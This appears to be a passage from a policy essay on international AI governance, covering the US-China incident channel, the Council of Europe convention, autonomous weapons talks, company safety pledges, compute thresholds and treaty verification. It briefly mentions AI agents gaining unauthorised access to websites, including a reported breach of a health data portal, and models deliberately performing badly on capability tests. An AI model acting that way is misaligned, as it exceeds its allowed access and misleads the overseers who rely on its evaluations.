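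The September agreement is vague but narrow in scope. China had previously favoured a comprehensive, multilateral approach to governing AI, including ethical guidelines. Lianhe Zaobao, citing reports by Reuters and the New York Times, describes the new arrangement as closer to the American preference for starting with warnings about incidents. When asked about this, China's foreign ministry said that the United Nations should remain the main channel but that China was also willing to talk to the United States. Leaving the wider questions to another forum probably made it easier to reach an agreement within a few months.

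### What counts as an incident

After the summit, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash, and who would be on the line for each side.

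Specialists who spoke to VOA, the American state broadcaster, described different kinds of incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks.

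These suggestions would impose different duties in a realistic case. Australia has reported that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. If an American AI agent breached a similar Chinese portal without causing damage, the United States would have to report it under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's.

Differing definitions of "incident" could do more damage than the case for ambiguous text assumed, because they could lead to missing messages as well as extra ones. Suppose China expects a call about any unauthorised access, while the United States intends to call only about serious harm. If Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a power company's network and receive no call, they might take the silence as a sign that the intrusion was deliberate, which is the misunderstanding the channel is meant to prevent. The governments could avoid this fairly easily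 by exchanging a list of examples, without agreeing on a general definition.

Triolo pointed out that each government would also first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. He thought the channel could be useful in periods of tension, but that its survival would depend on how the governments protected sensitive information.

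In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the channel was for "serious" incidents, a word missing from the September passages. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He had earlier mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. These remarks give some idea of what the American side wants, but China has not adopted them as a shared definition.

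### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it was good to have guardrails, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what "minimal basis" meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece, citing Reuters. The next day, at the White House, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further details of what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

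The Chinese account was more general. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The White House had not yet published its account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared after the summit.

The most specific commitment came from Bessent in a television interview on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it:

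- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes.
- The technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- No "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

If a commander orders an attack on a port and sends drones that choose their own targets once they arrive, the third version permits this because a human launched the operation. The first would probably forbid it, since no human takes part in the decision to strike each target. Whether the second forbids it depends on whether each strike counts as a major action or only as part of one.

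All three versions also leave open how much a human must do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations if the decisions reserved for humans are not clearly defined.

VOA also notes that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. The two countries' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was much narrower, but it was in writing. The new understanding seems to have been quicker to reach, but other governments can't tell which of Bessent's versions Xi accepted, if any. The Vienna Convention's rules on interpretation are little help because they apply to written treaties.

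Trump's other remarks suggest the guardrails will not include strict limits on development. In September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its AI work to China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips. Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

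The two presidents' next chance to put the Shenzhen understandings in writing was their fourth meeting, planned for mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. However, AsiaOne linked that meeting to unfinished business on tariffs, and Bessent announced no plan to write down the military understanding there.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, has produced a binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It requires parties to ensure that activities involving AI respect all three. The members negotiated it with the European Union and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel.

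Negotiations on the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI began in April 2022. The Council adopted the text in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Two years is quick for a group of that size, and the negotiators managed it partly by letting governments choose, or leave out, the duties they disagreed on most.

The main dispute was over whether the convention should cover private companies. The European Union wanted it to, while the United States and some others wanted duties for public authorities only. Under Article 3, every party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's detailed duties or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks.

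Two parties may both comply with the convention while regulating the same company differently. For example, a company that sells software that rejects job applicants might operate in both countries. One government might choose to apply the detailed duties, which include transparency and a way for people to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. The other might publish a voluntary code and call it an appropriate measure.

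This differs from constructive ambiguity because the declarations make the disagreement public. They show which course each government has chosen, so a parliament can see what it is ratifying. The vague word is "appropriate", and only a party that takes the second course benefits from it. But the same treaty can then require very different things of different members. In a limit on training, that would be as serious a weakness as letting parties opt out of a lower cap.

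The negotiators dealt with security through exclusions. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still be consistent with international law, and the convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a very dangerous model in its own data centre without the convention applying, at least until it tested the model on the public or released it.

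These exclusions are clearer than an ambiguous word would have been, but "national security interests" has no sharp boundary, and each government will probably decide for itself what the term covers. A police force's facial recognition system might count as national security in one country and as ordinary law enforcement in another.

The concessions helped to attract signatures. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in early 2025. The convention needs only five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members, but by mid-2025 it had none. The Biden administration signed for the United States, but Trump has since declared that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, so wording that satisfied American negotiators in 2024 may do little to secure ratification.

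### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They started without an agreed definition of autonomous weapons, and the definitions they favoured differed widely.

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This would include some existing systems, such as ship defences that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. In 2018 China proposed a much narrower definition, under which a lethal autonomous weapon had to operate without any human control, be impossible to switch off and be able to learn on its own in ways that exceeded human expectations. Few armies would want a weapon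 they couldn't switch off, so China could support a ban on using such weapons without giving up anything it was likely to build.

The missing definition made the talks harder. Evenimentul Zilei's *„Roboții ucigași” sunt la orizont*, a Romanian report on the 2021 review conference, describes the concept as vague and notes that it involves technology that also has civilian uses. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports uncertainty about how broad the limits should be. The conference ended without a decision to negotiate and sent the matter back to a group of experts.

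But the definition was probably not the main obstacle. According to Stern, Russia did not want to restrict itself in advance, and the United States preferred a non-binding text. A better definition would not have met either objection. From 2024 the chair's drafts contained a working description of the weapons fairly close to the American one, but the main opponents still refused to negotiate a treaty.

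An earlier agreement under the same convention supports this view. In 1995 the parties adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. They also needed consensus then, and they settled the wording in roughly two years. The subject was narrow and easy to define, but it also helped that few armed forces thought they needed such weapons, whereas military powers expect much more from autonomous drones.

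In 2023 the parties to the weapons talks gave their experts a mandate to formulate elements of an "instrument", without prejudging its nature. Supporters of a treaty could hope for a binding instrument, while opponents could expect a declaration. The mandate for climate talks agreed in Durban was similarly open and led to a treaty in four years, but the weapons talks have had no comparable result.

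The seventh review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Ukraine supported a protocol or was open to one, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, even though both sides in its war with Russia rely heavily on drones.

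After overnight talks, the delegates agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to making it binding. In WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls this a significant achievement but concedes that it could be viewed positively or negatively. Beatrice Fihn, who founded a group that campaigns on international law, thought the governments had only delayed the decision by two more years.

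Delegates can now work on a text without first deciding its legal force. But they have done so since 2023, so there is little reason to expect a different result unless the military powers change their minds. If the talks finish in 2028, they will have lasted about fourteen years. By then governments will have acquired more of these weapons, so they will have more to give up by accepting limits.

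On 20 November, the last scheduled day of the conference, Bessent told viewers that the United States and China agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions". If both governments meant this literally, they would already accept much of what the treaty's supporters want. The American position in Geneva makes it more likely that they meant only major operations, or that the United States accepts the principle only if it isn't binding.

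Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere, as campaigners suggested in 2021. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines. In 1996, a group of countries frustrated with weak rules agreed by consensus began separate talks, and within about a year they had a treaty banning the mines. The mine ban has an exact definition and many members, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined. A similar treaty on frontier AI would leave out the United States and China, whose companies lead the field, and would probably achieve much less than the mine ban has.

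### What companies promised in Washington and Seoul

AI companies have also made loosely worded promises, and outsiders have begun to check whether the companies keep them. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test models before release, protect them from theft and report publicly on their abilities and limits. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in 2024.

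The scope of these pledges was unclear from the start. In the July text, commitments about particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful" than the current industry frontier, which included GPT-4. A model could be better than GPT-4 at programming and worse at other tasks, and the text did not explain how to decide which was more powerful overall. Like "today" in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's definition, "current" could also refer to either a fixed or a moving frontier. If the frontier moved, a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader might never have to test its models.

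*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, using public evidence that each company had met each item. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that a thief would need to copy a model. The average score on this commitment was 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent.

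The scores measure how much companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero, and companies have some reason to keep security details from thieves. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a way outsiders can verify.

The rubric was also more precise than the original pledges. Companies had committed to "invest in" security safeguards, and arguably even a very small investment would meet that commitment. To score it, Wang and colleagues had to decide how much effort was adequate, and a company could reply that it had never promised that much. Their study also can't show whether clearer wording would have led to better conduct, because they had no comparable set of precise pledges.

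The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, combine a firm task with looser ones. The firm task was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company's framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them. If the company could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

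That last promise sounds as strong as anything in the proposed treaties, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. Other companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. METR, an American research group that tests AI models, counted twelve with published policies by March 2025. So within a few weeks of the deadline, a majority had met the firm requirement to publish a policy. Outsiders have found it much harder to judge whether companies are meeting the looser requirements.

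Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March 2025 but did not publish a report on its safety testing until some weeks later. In August, sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, while Google insisted that it was keeping them. The commitments call for transparency about how companies carry them out, but set no deadline for reporting on each model. A rule requiring a report on or before the day of release would have left less room for dispute, though the parties would still have had to decide whether an experimental version counts as a release.

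Companies' record is only weak evidence of how governments would treat a loosely worded agreement. A company can change its policy quickly and without a parliament's approval, and it may not last long enough to keep a promise. Inflection was one of the first seven signatories, and Microsoft hired most of its staff eight months after it made its commitments. Customers, employees and investors can also put pressure on a company in ways that have no close equivalent between governments.

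Governments can also turn a company's pledge into a legal duty. In 2025, California did this for part of the Seoul pledge by requiring large developers of frontier AI operating there to publish safety frameworks. No legislature could do the same to the United States or China, so making the understandings between them firmer would require both countries' consent.

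## Whether frontier AI can be defined precisely, and for how long

None of the agreements governments have reached on AI defines how powerful a system must be before limits apply. Most proposals for a stricter treaty use training computation as the measure, partly because no better one exists. A developer decides the size of a model and the amount of training data before training starts, so an inspector can calculate the computation in advance. Nobody can yet do the same for the model's abilities. Larger training runs have also tended to produce more capable models, and they need thousands of specialised chips, which governments can count.

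### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

A common estimate of training computation is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2.4 × 10¹²), or about 10²⁴ operations (FLOP).

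A treaty that adopted this formula would need to define N, or the parties could disagree about how much compute a model's training used. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With N at 37 billion, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues cite. With N at 671 billion, it gives 6 × 10²⁵, eighteen times as much. The lower figure is the right one because it counts the operations that the computers perform.

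### Proposed limits and real models

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four set numerical limits: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The other four focus on verification and do not specify a limit.

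For comparison with their limits, Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Outside estimates are roughly 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, though neither OpenAI nor xAI has published a figure for these two models.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Which of these five models it would have banned |
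|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | All five |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | GPT-4 and Grok 4 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | None |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | None |

The thresholds for the proposed bans differ by up to a thousandfold, mainly because the proposals would stop development at different points. Scher and colleagues chose a level that 50 to 100 models had already passed by mid-2025. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed a training run twice the size of Grok 4's. If the largest runs double in size every six months, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports, they would have reached that cap by about the start of 2026. A cap that allows further growth when it is proposed could therefore require developers to scale back by the time governments sign it.

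### How quickly a fixed number ages

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. If the computation needed falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in 1/log₁₀(r) years, which is about 2.1 years for r = 3, 1.3 years for r = 6 and 0.6 years for r = 60. Published estimates of r span this range.

The 3× figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, who looked at the main training runs of models from 2012 to 2023. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates 3.5× from the length of the tasks that models can complete. This estimate includes post-training, but part of the calculation is based on only two model families.

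In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of capability. They assumed that capability equals k ln F + b, where F is training FLOP and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k at 0.168 by averaging across three of Meta's Llama model families, comparing larger and smaller models within each family because those models shared a training recipe. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This rate is uncertain because the estimate of k varies between families, with one Llama family implying 4× a year and another 20×.

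MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses only models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with the least computation. In the median line, the computation needed falls 16× a year. An average that weights the lines by the author's judgement gives 60×. The paper's overall expectation for the following year is lower, at 20×. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of this work and settles on 10×.

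| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Range given | Years to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 2.1 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5× | Not compared here | 1.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1× to 50× | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× | 1.0 |
| MIRI, overall expectation | 20× | 2× to 200× | 0.8 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | Same data gives 16× at the median | 0.6 |

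These ranges are so wide partly because companies rarely publish their training computation. Comparisons between individual models can also mislead. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the computation. If that monthly gain continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

The same pair of models can be used to estimate roughly how long a cap might last. GPT-5 would have taken about 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a hundred times the cap in the MIRI draft. With research unrestricted, a developer could match GPT-5 without exceeding that cap after 4.2 years if training efficiency improved 3× a year, 2.6 years at 6×, or 1.1 years at 60×. Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, that would happen between September 2026 and late 2029.

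A cap on training compute might also slow the efficiency gains that make it outdated. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains it estimates, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. If that is right, developers who can't scale up would lose much of the benefit. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated from them to 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's author thinks much of the recent progress comes from better training data, which developers could keep improving under a cap.

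### What a training total leaves out

Post-training can make a model much more capable with little computation. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to new tasks, typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation of the main run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Epoch AI's review includes an estimate that individual post-training techniques have usually improved performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training computation would. Suppose a developer uses 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP in the main run and another 1 percent in post-training. The total is still just under 10²⁴, but the model might perform like one that took 5 × 10²⁴ or more. The MIRI draft's separate limits on post-training wouldn't prevent this, because the extra 9.9 × 10²¹ FLOP falls just below the level that needs approval.

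Developers can also use more computation when they run a model, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as one above it. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can reason at length. But a model of GPT-4's level probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its usual computation.

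*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a second, lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy computation when they run. This would close part of the gap, but drafters would have to decide how much a model must benefit for the lower threshold to apply. Since most leading models now reason at length, the lower threshold could also soon become the main one.

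Finally, a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, a method known as distillation. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training computation. A treaty could count the computation used to produce the training data, as the preamble to the EU's AI Act does. But generating a trillion tokens with a 500-billion-parameter teacher takes only about 10²⁴ FLOP. If training the teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP, the treaty's count would still omit about 99 percent of the computation behind the data. The treaty could count the teacher's training too, but then it could cover almost any model trained on AI-written text.

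### Capabilities, companies, chips and purposes

An agreement could define its scope by capability, since governments worry about what AI systems can do. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls a system "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm directly or substantially help to develop systems that can. The definition includes systems that somebody could modify to do either. It describes the concern well and would mean much the same in ten years, but inspectors can't determine what a model might do after modification just by testing the unmodified version.

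A more exact capability rule would specify a test and a pass mark. It might become outdated even faster than a compute threshold, since Ho and colleagues observe that models outgrow most benchmarks within years or even months. Drafters could avoid this by using a combined score that adds new tests over time and covering every model within a certain distance of the leader. On Ho and colleagues' scale, however, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress at the frontier. Small measurement errors would then determine which models the treaty covered. Developers also have to train a model before anyone can test it, and some could deliberately make it perform badly on the test.

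Heim and Koessler discuss several alternatives to raw computation in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), including "effective compute", which multiplies the computation used by the gain in efficiency since a base year. In principle, this keeps a limit current as efficiency improves, but the gain is hard to measure. Under Epoch AI's range of 2× to 50× for the yearly gain, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP one year after the base year would count as anything from 2 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁵, so governments would dispute the multiplier instead of the limit.

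A developer's size is easier to establish. California's law on frontier AI, for instance, reserves its heaviest duties for companies that train models above 10²⁶ FLOP and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A revenue test spares small firms, and auditors can check it. It suits a treaty between rivals less well, because the threat from a model doesn't depend on its developer's revenue, a military laboratory has no revenue, and a government could move a project to a small company.

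Limits on chips avoid some of the gaps in limits on total training computation, since the same chips train models and run them. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare cap processing speed as well as total computation. Miotti and colleagues propose a speed cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and Aguirre proposes 10²⁰. A computer would need more than three years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP at the lower speed, but less than four months at the higher one. A limit defined in units of a particular chip, such as the H100, stays the same when manufacturers release faster chips, but it becomes less protective as developers learn to do more with each operation.

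Definitions based on purpose, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, last longest. They are hard to apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose almost by definition, because a company that trains one can truthfully describe dozens of harmless purposes.

| Basis for scope | Clarity | Ease of measurement | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | High, once the text defines what counts | Fairly easy, and possible before training | Months to a few years |
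| Tested capabilities | High for a named test, low for a general danger | Hard, and only after training has begun | Long for the description, short for the test |
| Size of developer | High | Easy for companies, poor for state projects | Several years, but weakly tied to risk |
| Chips held | High | Easy at large sites, harder at small ones | Months to a few years |
| Intended purpose | Low for general-purpose models | Hard | Decades |

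### The European threshold

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a general term that it supplements with a compute threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this includes models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

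Companies still needed to know what counted as a general-purpose model and when a modified model became a new one. The Commission's AI Office proposed answers in April 2025 in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the draft treated a developer's modified model as distinct if the modification used more than 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a third of the level at which a model was presumed to be general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) appeared on 18 July, two weeks before the duties began to apply, and raised the general-purpose level from about 10²² to 10²³ FLOP.

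According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the final guidelines make a company responsible for somebody else's model if it modifies that model using more than a third of the original training computation. The rule is clear, but ordinary fine-tuning uses such a small fraction that most modifications will fall far below the threshold, however much they change what the model can do.

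The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final texts, the law firm Orrick expects the guidelines to keep changing with the technology. A treaty between rivals might have nobody to interpret or update its terms.

Governments also disagreed about the 10²⁵ figure itself. France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The Commission can change the figure without new legislation, and it listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But by April it had not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold,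 Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

France and Germany wanted a higher number, while the ageing calculation implies a lower one. Each makes sense for a different purpose. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models has to rise as training runs grow, by about fourfold a year if they double in size every six months. One meant to mark a fixed level of danger has to fall as methods improve. Starting from 10²⁵ FLOP, after two years the first would rise to 1.6 × 10²⁶ and the second, if methods improve threefold a year, would fall to 1.1 × 10²⁴, a difference of about 140-fold. If a treaty gives a number without stating its purpose, the parties can argue for changing it in either direction.

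### Defining deployment

Existing thresholds offer little help with deployment. Ansari compares the EU threshold, Britain's emerging code, and a revoked American order that required reports on training above 10²⁶ FLOP, and finds that none attaches a duty to inference.

Drafters could use another measure, such as the total computation a developer spends on running a model, but that total does not show what the model is being used for. With 10²⁴ FLOP, a 70-billion-parameter model can process about seven trillion tokens. That could be a million tokens each for seven million customers, or a billion each for seven thousand AI agents trying to build a more powerful successor. Most governments would worry much more about the agents.

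It is probably better to define deployment by a list of acts. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest such act and the hardest to undo. Barnett notes that the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, so anybody can copy them onto a single disk. Giving outsiders access through a website is almost as clear, provided that the agreement covers trial versions.

Internal use is the difficult case. A company could have an unreleased model write most of the code for its successor and call this testing. An agreement could list the permitted safety tests and treat every other use as deployment, including any use in AI research. That definition would be fairly exact, but a limit on use is much harder to apply than one on training. As Barnett points out, a model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few, so a government trying to control its use would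 have to inspect far smaller facilities.

### Exact numbers or lasting terms

Critics of numerical thresholds can take this as a reason to write the treaty in general terms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". A ban on training "catastrophically dangerous" systems would not need revision whenever training methods improved, and would cover distillation and long reasoning without naming them.

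Supporters of numerical thresholds can answer that a number is useful even when it is somewhat out of date. Heim and Koessler see a compute threshold as an initial filter for identifying models that regulators should examine more closely, and Ansari likewise considers thresholds necessary but not sufficient. How often the parties must revise the number depends on the rate of progress. With yearly reviews, the number would be off by a factor of three just before each revision if progress is 3× a year, and by a factor of sixty if it is 60×. Quarterly reviews at 60× would keep the error to a factor of about 2.8, roughly as good as yearly reviews at 3×. The parties could also begin with a margin of safety, though a tenfold margin would last only seven months at 60×.

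For a limit on training between two rival governments, a numerical threshold seems better than a general term, because under a general term they might still be arguing over whether a training run was covered when it finished. A general term is more useful as a supplement. The EU describes the danger in words and presumes that models above a numerical threshold pose it. This approach would give the parties a rule for ordinary cases and a stated purpose to guide revisions.

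Even well-maintained numerical thresholds would work only for a limited time. Barnett warns that compute-based rules would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second can do about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. Nobody knows how much computation such a model would take today, but suppose it is 10²⁶ FLOP. Ignoring limits on the chip's memory, the requirement would fall to what the chip can do in a year after about nine years if it shrank by a factor of 3 annually, six years at a factor of 6, and two and a half years at a factor of 60. A general term would still describe the danger after that, but governments would have no practical way to tell who was creating it.

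## What verification needs from the wording

A government that accepts a limit on training also has to find out whether its rival is complying. In arms control, exact wording helped most when the other side could observe the relevant facts. For frontier AI, most of those facts are inside data centres, so two clauses that look equally precise can differ greatly in how easy they are to check.

Suppose a party declares a training run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under a cap of 10²⁴. Its rival will ask whether the run was really that size, whether the party's known data centres did anything it hasn't reported, and whether it has secret data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in much the same way. The party can answer the first question with records and tests. The other two are harder because it has to show that something did not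 happen.

### Where the evidence would come from

A chip register would give every AI chip an identifier and record its movements from the factory to the data centre, and eventually its destruction. This is practical because few companies are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates registers as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

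Registers work better for new chips than for old ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Governments could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain untraced. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) still consider tracking chips more promising than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

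National technical means are the tools a state uses to observe another without its help, such as satellites and intercepted signals. Satellites can usually find a data centre with 10,000 or more H100-class chips, but they become much less reliable for smaller sites, and they can't show what the chips are computing. Treaty text can protect these tools. In a database of 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses against interfering with national technical means and seven against concealment. All seventeen were in bilateral treaties, so an AI treaty with many parties would have no precedent in that database for including them.

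On-site inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors could count chips, install cameras and check that declared chips stay where they are. Governments have accepted very intrusive inspections before. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years. Staffing could be a problem, however. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also want unusual patterns of computing to trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. Drafters would then have to define exactly which patterns count as unusual.

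Devices on chips could record what the chips do. The H100 already counts operations, but its designers intended the counters for debugging, not for monitoring an owner who wants to cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

Devices placed beside the chips could intercept data passing between the chips or measure their power use. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that developing such devices might take as little as several months of focused work. The parties could make them with older manufacturing methods and inspect them together, whereas nobody can check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*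 (2026) proposes a method of this type that would provide raw evidence of how a cluster used its computing power, but it does not deal with undeclared chips.

Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed widely about how long it would take to develop hardware that rival states could rely on. The most optimistic estimate was two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic experts considered it impossible.

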